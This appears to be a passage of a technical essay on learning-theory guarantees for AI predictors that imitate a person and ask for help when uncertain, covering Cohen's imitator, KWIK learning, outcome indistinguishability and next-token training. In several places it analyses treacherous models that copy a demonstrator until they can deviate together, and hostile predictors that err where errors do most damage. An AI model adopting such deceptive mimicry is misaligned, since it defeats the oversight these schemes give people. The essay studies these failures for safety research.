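| Approve | 0.700 | 0.694 | 0.692 | 0.692 | 0.6976 |
| Refuse | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.2016 |
| Ask for more information | 0.099999 | 0.099999 | 0.099999 | 0.099999 | 0.1008 |
| Transfer everything | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.008001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001008 |

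No two candidates are more than 0.008 apart, so a learner with ε = 0.01 would not query. If it averaged the three, it would give the transfer a probability of 0.0027, or about 2,700 transfers in a million questions. The minimum rule keeps the rate at 1.008 in a million.

The price of the rule depends on S. Start with A's probabilities, which sum to 1, and lower them to B's wherever B's are smaller. This removes exactly the total variation distance between A and B, which is at most ε. Lowering the result to C's probabilities removes at most another ε. With m candidates there are m − 1 such steps, so

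S ≥ 1 − (m − 1)ε

The total falls this low when each candidate underrates a different answer. At ε = 0.01, three candidates can inflate a probability by at most 2%, but 51 candidates can double it, and with 101 candidates the formula sets no limit. To stay within 1% of the good candidate's probabilities, a pool of 100 candidates must agree to within about 0.0001. The number of human answers needed grows as 1/ε², so this takes up to 10,000 times as many answers as agreement to within 0.01. Taylor thought the minimum rule would not change her analysis much, which is true only when the list of candidates is short.

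### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, take the same minimum but do not divide by S. The missing probability is instead the chance that their imitator asks the person, whom they call the demonstrator. The imitator acts in an environment that never restarts, so one wrong action can change everything that follows. It starts with a prior over a possibly infinite list of models of the demonstrator, then repeats these steps.

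1. Rank the models by posterior weight, which depends only on the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. Keep a model if its weight is at least α (alpha, a small number set by the builder) times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it, and act on those probabilities.
4. With the remaining probability, query the demonstrator, who then picks the action.

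For example, if four models have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 and α is 0.1, the imitator keeps the first two. It drops the third because 0.08 is less than a tenth of 0.98, the sum of the first three weights. The imitator keeps all three candidates in the table above, so it would act alone 99.2% of the time and ask the owner the other 0.8%.

Suppose the true model is among those kept, and let θ (theta) be the probability that the imitator queries the demonstrator. The imitator takes any given action on its own with at most the demonstrator's probability of taking it, and queries add at most θ times that probability. The action's total probability is therefore at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's, so Christiano's relative bound holds at each step with ε = θ.

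This depends on keeping the true model. If its prior weight is w, Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator keeps it forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The proof resembles the fair-game argument for KWIK learning. One divided by the true model's posterior weight starts at 1/w and does not rise on average, so its chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α/w. If w is 0.001 and α is 0.00001, the imitator has at most a 1% chance of dropping the true model.

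That result also answers a worry raised in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's announcement of the work. The worry was that deceptive models might copy the demonstrator perfectly until they had pushed the true model out of the kept set, then all deviate together. Cohen replied that this will not happen if α is low enough. If a single kept model deviates, it only causes a query. The one remaining effect he saw was that such a model could lower the probability of an action that conflicted with its goals, which would shift behaviour slightly towards other actions the demonstrator might take. A ceiling on each probability does not prevent this.

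### How strong the guarantee is

An imitator that always queried would match the demonstrator perfectly, so the result needs a limit on queries. Cohen and colleagues show that the sum of the cubes of all the query probabilities has an expected value of at most

A × (24/w + 12) / α³

where A is the number of possible actions. Queries can continue forever under this limit, but they must become rarer.

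In a simulation, the imitator stood in for a travel agency employee who knows the tastes of three fussy clients and recommends restaurants to them. Each recommendation has four yes/no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 531,441 possible models of the employee. A client quits if the recommendations become 100 times more likely under some other set of tastes than under the client's own. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client quit. The imitator asked the employee an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps that involved a request.

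For the same simulation, where α is 10⁻¹⁴, the formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum it limits cannot have been more than a few hundred, because the cube of a probability is never larger than the probability. The simulation is evidence that the method can work when the list contains the truth and the models differ in ways that ordinary requests reveal, but the theorem is almost no help in forecasting how many queries such a system will make.

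The main theorem applies to whole sequences of events. If an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, it is also unlikely with the imitator acting, as long as the imitator never drops the true model and an action's consequences do not depend on who chose it. The upper bound on the event's probability under the imitator approaches zero as its probability under the demonstrator approaches zero.

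This limit falls very slowly. The factor (1 + θ) applies at every step, so the factors multiply over a run. The limit on the cubes still allows the sum of the query probabilities to grow as the number of steps to the power 2/3. Even in the easiest case, with two equally likely models, two actions, α = 0.05 and a single decision, the theorem's limit drops below 100% only for events that the demonstrator gives a probability below about 10⁻⁴³. A one-in-a-million transfer is far too likely for the theorem to cover, although the single-step bound covers it easily.

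Christiano's example with N hypotheses and N decisions showed that the number of queries can grow as 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the true model, and Cohen conceded that his proven bound was worse. Since α must be smaller than w, a smaller w also calls for a smaller α. When w is small, halving both w and α makes the limit on the sum of cubes nearly 16 times as large, so the limit grows roughly as the fourth power of 1/w.

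Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the demonstrator act alone at first, so that the true model gains weight before the imitator takes over. This works against models that fail on ordinary observations, but it helps little against treacherous models, which agree with the true model during that time.

Christiano also asked Cohen how the number of queries depends on ε if the builder wants the chance of catastrophe to be at most (1 + ε) times the demonstrator's. Christiano wanted a very small ε because errors accumulate when a computation consults the predictor many times. He expected the number of queries to grow at least as fast as 1/ε, and Cohen doubted that slower growth was possible. Cohen thought the method could achieve such a bound, but he had not proved it. The closest bound he had proved included a constant factor of "like 40" and depended on the prior. He was 75% confident that the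 weakness was in his proof technique and not in the algorithm, and the announcement included a request for help in tightening the bounds.

He also questioned whether waiting for an answer is always safe. If many well-behaved systems stopped to ask at the same moment, the pause could do damage.

### Asking about unfamiliar questions

Cohen's imitator needs a prior that includes the true person, and Bayesian updating over a rich class of models usually takes too much computation. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) replace the prior with an assumption about similarity. Their learner receives an input in each of T rounds and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what action to take.

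In this model, the payoff in a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. A 99.99% chance in each of 10,000 rounds leaves a 37% chance overall, so a low average risk is not enough. Regret here means the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in real life we observe whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

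Local generalization is the assumption that what the learner knows about one input carries over to similar ones. Suppose the mentor has shown the right action for input x′, and the learner uses that action for input x. The assumption is that this changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant the learner doesn't need to know.

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that in general a learner either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Their proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing which is safe in one section gives no information about the others.

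Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, with L = 1. At least 9,000 sections never get a query, and the learner can only guess there, so it is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. With about 450,000 wrong guesses, the learner's chance of getting through all the rounds is roughly 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to get through.

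The proof works because the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary online setting, where no mistake is fatal. Plaut and colleagues give two conditions, either of which is enough.

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner.
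- The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every combination of two actions. The inputs must also come from distributions that are not too concentrated, though these may change over time.

A mentor who approves every purchase below some fixed price illustrates the difference. The class of such policies has VC dimension 1, but its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep naming prices inside the range where the cutoff might lie. The learner can still succeed if prices come from a reasonably spread-out distribution.

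Under either condition, both the total regret and the share of rounds with a query approach zero as T grows. The algorithm keeps a weighted list of policies and updates the weights after occasional random queries, which limits the number of mistakes. Before taking an action, it finds the nearest earlier input on which it saw the mentor take that action, and asks the mentor if that input is too far from the current one. Any mistake it makes is therefore on a familiar kind of input, where local generalization keeps the loss small. Without local generalization, every departure from the mentor might be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues show that no learner could succeed, even under the second condition.

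### When a mistake closes off the future

A system has to do its work as well as avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments where each action affects what happens next and some actions are irreversible. The paper describes a learner choosing between two untried doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, the learner cannot tell which is which.

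Some earlier definitions of regret compare the learner with a better policy only in the situations the learner actually reaches. A learner behind the bad door then has no regret, because every action there is equally poor. The follow-up instead compares two runs from the same start, one by the mentor and one by the learner, so a learner that chooses the bad door has nearly the maximum regret.

The proof shows that any algorithm with a strong enough guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Its total shortfall in reward is at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe problem. That regret approaches zero as T grows, so the average shortfall per step and the rate of queries do too.

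The number of queries grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe a situation. Leaving out constants, a million steps would require about 32,000 queries for n = 1, 534,000 for n = 10 and 934,000 for n = 100. In the last case, the algorithm would query the mentor at nearly every step. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large and state that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Starting with a set of recorded mentor decisions could reduce the number of queries considerably, but they leave that to future work.

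The learner must also measure distances between situations perfectly, which means always recognising an unfamiliar case. On an X-ray, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat them as similar. Written questions pose the same problem, because adding the word "not" barely changes the text but can reverse the right answer.

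Both papers by Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor, here the person being predicted, always gives the same answer to the same question. A person who approves the same purchase seven times in ten does not fit this assumption, and neither result limits how often a learner would give that person's rarest answers.

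## Judging what a predictor with limited compute can achieve

Most of the guarantees so far require a Bayes-optimal candidate. A predictor with limited compute may still be very good, but it lacks a property that the earlier proofs used at every step.

### The protection that Bayes-optimality gives

Let P be the correct Bayes-optimal prediction for some question, and let Q be a rival's prediction from the same data. Given everything observed so far, the answer really does follow P, so the rival's expected log loss exceeds P's by

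Σ P(y) ln(P(y) / Q(y))

This sum is never negative, and it is zero only if Q equals P. The same is true of the total over any set of questions, because it is true of each question separately. Even if an adversary picks the questions one at a time in light of earlier answers, no rival will do better on average over the people the prior allows.

The adversary must, however, pick each question before seeing its answer. Suppose a person says yes 70% of the time and P assigns yes a probability of 70%. An adversary who saw the answers first could keep only the questions answered no. P would then lose 1.20 nats on each, while a rival that always gives 50% would lose 0.69.

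A bounded predictor has no such protection, even when the choice comes first. A predictor without time to compute the last digit of the ten-billionth prime loses 1.39 nats on that question, while a rival that uses all its time on prime numbers loses nothing. If the builder happens to score the two on questions about primes, the rival scores better by 1.39 nats a question, however badly it predicts everything else. Taylor described this danger in her later note.

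### A person no efficient learner can predict

The gap between limited and unlimited computation can be as wide as possible. Suppose a person picks a secret key of 128 random bits and answers every yes/no question by running a short program on the question and the key. Cryptographers call such a program a pseudorandom function if nobody without the key can tell its answers from coin flips in any feasible amount of time. Nobody has proved that these functions exist, but much of modern encryption relies on them. (A bank clerk who approves a transfer only if its code matches the one that the bank's secret key produces is doing something similar.)

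After seeing 148 of this person's answers, a learner with unlimited computation can predict every later answer almost with certainty. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and each answer rules out roughly half of the wrong ones that remain. After 148 answers, the chance that any wrong key still fits is about one in a million.

An efficient learner with the same 148 answers, or with 148 million, still has 50% accuracy and a log loss of 0.69 nats on new questions. Its total variation distance from the Bayes-optimal prediction is 0.5. Trying every key at 10¹⁸ per second would take about 11 trillion years. So if pseudorandom functions exist, we cannot prove that an efficient learner will come within 0.05 of the Bayes-optimal prediction for every possible person.

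However, the person's own program with the right key written into it is fast and predicts this person perfectly. So "the best prediction a limited AI system can make" could mean either the best forecast that any fast program gives or the best that a fast learner can find. Here the two differ by 0.5.

A related result needs no unproved assumption. It measures computation by circuit size, the number of logic gates in a fixed network. *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, 2009) shows that for any size s there is a yes/no function that no circuit of size s gets right on more than 55% of questions, but that a circuit larger by a factor polynomial in the length of the question gets right every time. A moderate increase in computation can therefore raise accuracy from near chance to 100%, and the smaller circuit's results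 would give no sign of this beforehand.

### Passing every test on a list

If a predictor can't be expected to come close to the ideal prediction, its builder can instead list tests that it must pass. Trevisan and colleagues proved that a predictor that passes them all always exists, however complicated the person is, and that the compute it needs depends only on the tests and ε.

Let g(x) be the probability that the person says yes to question x, and let h(x) be the predictor's estimate of that probability. A test f gives each question a weight between 0 and 1, and the gap it detects is the average of f(x) × (g(x) − h(x)) over questions drawn from a fixed distribution. For example, f might be 1 for purchases with borrowed money and 0 for everything else. A gap of −0.2 then means that, in every 100 questions of all kinds, the predictor overestimates by 20, on average, the number of borrowed-money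 purchases the person would say yes to.

The procedure is short.

1. Set h(x) to 1/2 for every question.
2. Look for a test on the list with a gap larger than ε in either direction.
3. If there is one, add ε × f(x) to h(x) for every question, or subtract it if the gap is negative. Raise any result below 0 to 0 and lower any result above 1 to 1. Then go back to step 2.
4. If there is none, stop.

To see that it must stop, follow the squared error, which is the average of (g(x) − h(x))². It starts at no more than 1/4, because no probability is further than 1/2 from 1/2. Adding ε × f lowers it by 2ε times the gap and raises it by at most ε². Since the gap is above ε, the squared error falls by more than 2ε² − ε² = ε². Cutting the results off at 0 and 1 only moves them closer to g. The squared error can't go below zero, so the number of corrections is at most

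1 / (4ε²)

which is 100 for ε = 0.05. This form of the proof follows Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, whose count is slightly higher because they also round the numbers. Trevisan and colleagues worked on a scale from −1 to 1 and got the same count once one converts the units.

Suppose half of all proposed purchases use borrowed money, and the person approves 10% of those and 90% of the others. The list has one test for each kind. At the start, the gap on borrowed-money purchases is 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −0.2, so the procedure lowers their forecast from 0.5 to 0.45. After six such corrections, the forecast is 0.20 and the gap is exactly −0.05, so the procedure stops changing it. Six more corrections raise the forecast for the other purchases to 0.80. The procedure makes 12 corrections in total, far fewer than 100.

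The proof assumes the gaps are known, but a builder has to estimate them from the person's answers. For a list of a million tests, about 61,000 answers are enough to give a 99% chance that every estimate is within 0.025 of the true gap. The number of answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. But each correction changes the gaps, and it is safest to collect a fresh set of answers each time, so the total can be many times larger.

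### What passing the tests is worth

In the example, the final forecasts of 0.20 and 0.80 are each 0.10 from the truth, although ε is 0.05. This can happen because the gap is an average over all questions, including those to which the test gives no weight. If a test picks out a fraction q of the questions, passing it guarantees only that the average error on those questions is at most ε/q. With ε = 0.05 and a kind of purchase that makes up 1% of the total, that limit is 5, which is useless because an error in a probability can't exceed 1. To lower the limit to 0.05, the builder would have to set ε to 0.0005, and the procedure might then need a million corrections. Christiano's hostile hypothesis, which goes wrong on a handful of chosen questions, would pass easily.

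Errors can also cancel within a group. If the person always approves buying property with borrowed money and always refuses buying shares with it, and the two cases are equally common, a forecast of 50% for both passes the borrowed-money test. Only a test that separates property from shares would detect the error. In the extreme case, the person with the secret key, a constant forecast of 50% passes every efficient test from the start, so the procedure never corrects it, and it stays 0.5 from the truth on every question.

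Trevisan and colleagues point this out, but they also show that h is nearly as good as anything on the list. If the person always gives the same answer to the same question, and the tests include various forecasting rules, the average error of h is at most about twice that of the best of these rules, plus a term of the order of ε.

A simple case shows where the factor of two comes from. If the person says yes to 90% of questions and no test on the list detects a pattern in the other 10%, the rule "always yes" is wrong by 0.10 on average. A forecast of 90% on every question is wrong by 0.1 on nine questions in ten and by 0.9 on the tenth, which averages 0.18. Most of this difference comes from stating a probability instead of committing to yes or no. For a bounded predictor, "nearly as good as every rule on this list" is a usable substitute for Taylor's "some pretty good prediction", and it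 can be stated without reference to Bayes-optimality.

The predictor uses more compute than the tests. To compute h(x), it has to run every test that led to a correction, so at ε = 0.05 it can use 100 times as much compute as the most compute-intensive test. Trevisan and colleagues' result on circuits shows that some extra compute is unavoidable in general. For any limit on the predictor's size, there is a person whom no predictor within that limit can imitate well enough to pass a somewhat larger test.

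However, *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) shows that for every person there is a predictor, called a "supersimulator", that passes tests much larger than itself. The proof runs the same procedure but expands the list of tests after each correction, so that it always includes tests far larger than the current predictor. The squared error can still fall only a limited number of times, so at some stage the predictor passes even these larger tests.

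The earlier barrier still applies if the builder fixes the predictor's size first. Here the person being predicted determines the size, which may be enormous. For ε = 0.1, questions of n bits and tests as large as the hundredth power of the predictor's size, Dwork and Tankala show only that the size lies between n and n to the power 10³⁰⁰. The result settles a theoretical question but gives a builder no reason to expect a small predictor to pass large tests.

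### Judges who see the answer

The tests so far look only at the question, but a judge trying to tell the predictor from the person would also look at the answer. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) built a framework around such judges. In the version used in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022), the judge sees a randomly drawn question and one answer, from either the person or the predictor. The predictor is indistinguishable for a given class of judges if no judge in the class accepts the person's answers and the predictor's answers at rates that differ by more than ε.

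The regularity theorem already covers this for yes/no answers. For any judge, let f(x) be the judge's chance of accepting a yes to question x minus the chance of accepting a no. The difference between the judge's acceptance rates for the person's answers and the predictor's is exactly the gap that f detects. Although f can be negative, it stays between −1 and 1, which is all the proof needs. So 100 corrections are still enough at ε = 0.05, and no judge in the class can then tell the person from the predictor more than 52.5% of the time from one answer.

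Unlike Taylor's claim, this limit also applies to a friend who knows the person well, as long as the class of judges includes the friend's way of judging. This is because the procedure checks each judge against the person's real answers. But the limit is an average over questions, so a friend who can tell the machine's answer from the person's on one question in a thousand barely affects it.

Dwork and colleagues rank their definitions by how much the judge can see of the predictor. At the lowest level, the judge sees only the question and the answer. At the next, the judge also sees the predictor's stated probability and can check, for instance, whether the person really says yes to 80% of the questions marked 80%. This level is equivalent to multicalibration, which matters when choosing between predictors. At a higher level, the judge can ask the predictor further questions, and at the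 top, the judge can read its code. Dwork and colleagues show how to build predictors for every level and prove that the stricter levels need more computation.

### More than two answers

The same idea works for M possible answers if the builder follows log loss instead of squared error. A test f(x, y) now gives a weight between 0 and 1 to each question and answer together. Whenever the person's average on some test exceeds the predictor's by more than ε, the builder multiplies the probability of each answer y by e to the power 4ε × f(x, y), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. (If the predictor's average is the higher one, the test 1 − f does the same job.) Each correction lowers the average excess log loss by at least 2ε². A predictor that starts by treating all answers as equally likely has an excess of at most ln M, so the number of corrections is at most

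ln M / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.05 this comes to 138 for two answers and about 1,400 for a thousand.

The rescaling takes the most computation, because the predictor has to run each test on every possible answer. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) covers answers whose length in bits is at most proportional to the logarithm of the question's length, which keeps the number of possible answers manageable. It strengthens the leakage simulation lemma, an earlier extension of the regularity theorem. Dwork and Tankala note that when judges also see the predictor's stated probabilities, the computation required by known methods grows exponentially with the number of possible answers.

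Free text is far outside this range. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 100-word answers. The number of corrections would be high but feasible, at most about 184,000, but making each one requires adding up 10⁴⁰⁰ probabilities, which no computer can do.

### When every candidate is somewhat wrong

Someone choosing among a few candidate predictors may want a guarantee of accuracy on each question rather than on average. "Knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning provides this guarantee if one of the candidates is correct. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) studied agnostic KWIK learning, in which even the best candidate may be wrong by a limited amount.

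Suppose the person rates each purchase between 0 and 1 and always gives the same purchase the same rating. One of K candidate predictors is always within D of the person's rating. The learner is given D but not the identity of that candidate. It drops any candidate whose prediction differs from an answer by more than D. For each new purchase, it finds the lowest and highest predictions among the remaining candidates.

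If the highest and lowest predictions from the remaining candidates are more than 2D apart, the learner asks the person for the rating. No rating can be within D of both predictions, so each query eliminates at least one candidate. The good candidate is never eliminated, so with K candidates the learner makes at most K − 1 queries. If the two predictions are no more than 2D apart, the learner predicts their midpoint, which is within D of the good candidate's prediction and therefore within 2D of the person's rating. With ten candidates and D = 0.1, nine queries are enough to predict every other rating to within 0.2.

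No learner with a fixed limit on queries can guarantee an error below 2D. Suppose D = 0.1, one candidate always predicts 0.4, and another always predicts 0.6. As long as the person answers 0.5, both candidates are within D and the learner can eliminate neither. After the learner's last query, the next true rating could be 0.3, which is consistent with the first candidate, or 0.7, which is consistent with the second. Any prediction is at least 0.2, or 2D, from one of these two ratings.

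The loss is greater if the person's answers vary, because the proof of the K/ε² bound no longer works. A wrong candidate can now make up for large errors on some queries by doing better on others. Suppose the true chance of yes is 50% on every question and the good candidate always predicts 60%. A second candidate predicts 50% on 95 of every 100 questions and 90% on the other five. The good candidate's average excess squared error is 0.01, and the second candidate's is 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.008. A learner that compares total squared error will eventually drop the good candidate, which is never off by more than 0.1, for one that is sometimes off by 0.4.

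The limit D also has to hold on the hardest possible question. When a candidate with limited compute has to predict someone who holds a secret key, D is at least 0.5, so 2D is at least 1 and a guarantee of being within 2D rules nothing out. The guarantee is useful only where the builder can restrict the questions to those that some candidate can handle.

### Competing with every efficient program

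Kosoy's theory of optimal predictor schemes compares a predictor with all efficient programs instead of a short list. The questions come from a fixed distribution, and for each one the predictor estimates a number between 0 and 1, such as the person's chance of saying yes. The predictor needs a source of sample questions, each with a number that is right on average. A record of the person's answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, is enough because Kosoy's weaker definition of such a source allows the numbers to vary by any amount around the true average.

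The predictor has a budget j and works as follows.

1. Take the first j programs from a list of all possible programs, in a fixed order.
2. Run each one on j² sample questions and record its average squared error.
3. Answer the real question with the program that had the lowest error.

The variation in the person's own answers adds the same amount to every program's expected error, so it doesn't affect their ranking. An average over j² samples is accurate to about 1/j, which is enough to keep a bad program from winning by luck among j competitors. Kosoy proves that the predictor's expected squared error is at most that of any competing efficient program, plus a term that shrinks towards zero as the budget grows.

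A predictor that is optimal in this sense also passes efficient tests, which follows from running the regularity theorem's calculation in reverse. Suppose no efficient program has a squared error more than 0.0025 below the predictor's. If an efficient test detected a gap of more than 0.05, then correcting the forecast by 0.05 times the test would lower the squared error by more than 0.0025, and the corrected forecast would also be an efficient program. This contradicts the assumption, so no efficient test detects a gap above 0.05.

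The secret key example doesn't contradict Kosoy's theorem. The perfect program for that person contains 128 random bits, so it comes after some 10³⁸ others on a list that puts shorter programs first. Kosoy's comparison class includes only programs whose built-in information grows with the logarithm of the problem size, so it excludes programs containing a key that grows faster than that.

The long list is also the method's practical weakness. A budget of 1,000 requires a billion test runs but covers only programs of up to about nine bits. Covering all programs of 100 bits would take a budget above 10³⁰. Kosoy's result precisely defines "as good as any efficient predictor" and shows that this standard can be met in principle, but it doesn't give the accuracy of a particular system after a particular amount of training.

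### Answers written word by word

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before, so small errors can add up. If the model has a 1% chance at each word of writing something the person would not have written, a 200-word answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one such word. After the first, the model is continuing a text the person would not have written, and its training data may contain nothing like it.

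Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, examined how badly this harms a learner that only has recordings of the person. The older analysis counts the steps on which the learner differs from the person. If each answer gets one overall score between 0 and 1, it limits the learner's average shortfall to roughly

H × ln K / n

for answers of H words, K candidates and n recorded answers, leaving out constants. With 500 words, 1,000 candidates and 1,000 recordings this is about 3.5, which is useless for a score that cannot exceed 1.

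Foster and colleagues show that a learner that minimises log loss does much better. The log losses of the individual words add up to the log loss of the whole answer, so the learner is in effect comparing candidates on entire answers. If the person always answers the same way and the candidates apply the same rule at every step, the factor H disappears, and the limit in the example falls to about 0.007.

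The limit also doesn't depend on answer length for people whose answers vary, if the total score stays between 0 and 1. If each step instead earns its own point, so that longer answers can score higher, the number of recordings needed for such people may grow with the square of the length. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. The result on text was largely the same but less clear.

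All this assumes that one candidate matches the person exactly. Foster and colleagues say that their main results extend to the case where none does, but they leave a thorough study of it to others.

Choosing by log loss can give a very bad result in that case. Suppose the person writes one answer in a thousand in a second language. Candidate A matches the person on everything else but predicts that language poorly, with a loss 10 nats higher than necessary on each word. With 500-word answers, its average excess loss is 0.001 × 500 × 10 = 5 nats. Candidate B writes like the person only 2% of the time and otherwise produces nonsense. Its excess loss is ln 50, or 3.9 nats. B therefore has the lower log loss, although A is within about 0.001 of the person in total variation and B is 0.98 away. A's excess loss is proportional to answer length, so with 100-word answers it would be only 1 nat,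 and A would have the lower log loss.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when no candidate is exactly right, the error of a model trained to predict the next token can exceed the best candidate's by a factor proportional to H. Some improvement on the usual training objective may be possible, but the paper finds "little hope" that any efficient method can do substantially better in the worst case. It leaves open whether a learner could escape the limit by asking the person further questions, as the systems Taylor and Christiano had in mind can do.

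### Next-token training and bounded tests

A weaker guarantee is still possible despite the worst case for total variation. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) shows that ordinary training can produce a model that passes a list of tests without anyone writing the tests down.

Each test takes a piece of the person's real text and a continuation of k tokens, then accepts or rejects the continuation. A test's advantage is the difference between its acceptance rates for the person's continuation and for the model's, averaged over starting points. The models and the tests are both recurrent neural networks, which process text one token at a time with a fixed amount of working memory.

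If a test of limited size has an advantage of α, making the continuations it associates with the model less likely can lower the model's log loss by at least α²/(4k) per token. A slightly larger network can make this correction because it can contain both the old model and the test. So if a slightly larger network, trained to the lowest loss it can reach, improves by less than ε²/(4k) per token, no such test had an advantage above ε. For ε = 0.05 and k = 10, the threshold is 0.00006 nats per token.

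This criterion is convenient because a builder can observe a model's log loss but not the lowest loss any predictor could reach. The builder trains two networks of neighbouring sizes and compares their losses. The loss per token starts no higher than the logarithm of the vocabulary's size, so moving up to the next size can bring a large improvement only a limited number of times. If the builder picks the first size at random from a range with ten times that many sizes, the first comparison has at least a 90% chance of meeting the threshold.

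The network's size grows as a polynomial in k, in 1/ε and in the size of the tests, and does not depend on the length of the document. Its running time is at least exponential in k/ε², because the correction must consider every possible k-token continuation. With k = 10 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives roughly 10¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ steps, ignoring an unknown constant in the exponent.

Cao and Vempala think that some extra computation of this kind is unavoidable for certain texts. Their example is a document that states a large number and then its prime factors. Someone who picks the primes first and multiplies them can write it quickly, and a small test can check it by multiplying the factors. A model that receives the number first has to factor it, which computer scientists believe is infeasible for large enough numbers. If a person's answers come from calculations that are easy to check but hard to carry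 out, a model with a realistic running time will fail simple tests.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss for its size. In practice, developers use gradient descent, which adjusts the network in small steps and is not guaranteed to find that network. The theorem does not establish how many of the person's documents are needed for training, a question Cao and Vempala list among the problems for future work.

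## Choosing between predictors when one specialises in the scored questions

Taylor warned that a learner can discard its best all-round predictor because another does better on the scored questions. She gave no figures, so the example below uses invented ones.

### How the specialist wins

A learner has 100 candidates and is allowed a 1% chance of failure. One candidate, the generalist, has an excess log loss of 0.02 nats on every question. Another, the specialist, has an excess of 0.005 nats on a set of questions S and 0.51 nats on all others. These losses would arise, for instance, if the person says yes to half of all questions, the generalist always gives yes a probability of 60%, and the specialist gives it 45% on S and 10% elsewhere. In total variation distance, the generalist is 0.10 from the person everywhere, while the specialist is 0.05 away on S and 0.40 away elsewhere.

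On a question in S, the two forecasts differ by 0.15, so a KWIK learner with ε = 0.05 asks the person and adds each candidate's log loss to its total. It drops any candidate whose total is ln(100/0.01), or 9.2 nats, above a rival's. If every scored question comes from S, the generalist falls behind by 0.015 nats per question on average, and the learner drops it after about

9.2 / 0.015 ≈ 613

questions. (Luck in the person's answers could move this by several hundred either way.) Suppose the specialist is then the only survivor. No other forecast can disagree with it, so the learner never asks again and issues the specialist's forecasts on every question outside S. If S makes up a tenth of the questions the system goes on to face, the average excess loss has risen from 0.02 nats to 0.46, although on the scored questions it fell.

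The step of the elimination argument that fails is the claim that a rival's likelihood ratio behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. That claim needs the protected candidate to state the true probabilities, so that they cancel. Here the average multiplier for the specialist's ratio against the generalist is

0.5 × (0.45/0.60) + 0.5 × (0.55/0.40) = 1.06

so the game favours the specialist on every question in S. The specialist really does predict better there. The error lies in applying a result from S to all other questions. That would be safe if one candidate were Bayes-optimal, because such a candidate has the lowest expected loss on any subset of questions.

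### Weak predictors and hostile ones

A bounded predictor may be weak outside the scored questions because it used its computation on them. Its errors are then unrelated to how much the answers matter, and a broad check will reveal them. A hostile predictor could answer nearly everything well and deliberately answer badly where errors do the most damage. The arguments about whether a pool of predictors would contain a hostile one are mostly theoretical.

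Taylor estimated the share of honest candidates in *How likely is a random AGI to be honest*, the source of the figure of 1 in 4,000 for honesty among human concepts. She assumed the worst case, in which every candidate that predicts people well is an agent with its own goals, and asked how often such a goal would be compatible with always answering honestly. She checked the 1 in 4,000 against the frequency of the word "honest" in English text, which is about six in every million words. She was unsure which figure to trust, so she provisionally used 1 in 100,000. Multiplying this by the same 3% allowance for an AI system's human-like concepts gives a share of about 1 in 3 million. She thought the true share was very likely at least 1 in 100 million, and somewhat likely above 1 in a million.

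If 1 in 3 million candidates were honest, a builder would need about 10 million candidates for a 95% chance of including an honest one. The KWIK formula would then require about 166 billion human answers at ε = 0.05. Nearly all of these answers are needed only because of the worst-case assumption. If half of the successful candidates were good at predicting and had no further goal, a pool of ten would have a 99.9% chance of including at least one of them.

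Christiano replied that a builder needs a system that continues to predict what the person would say, so that is what should be counted, rather than honesty. What the person would say can be defined physically as whatever they enter into a particular program when the computer's random number generator selects a question for them. He also argued that an honest model is simpler than a dishonest one because it is the dishonest one without the last step. This argument is clearest for a network in which every step of computation has its own adjustable number, because any extra reasoning then means more numbers to specify. Even if the argument holds, training may not find the simplest predictor that fits.

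### Hostile hypotheses in a broad prior

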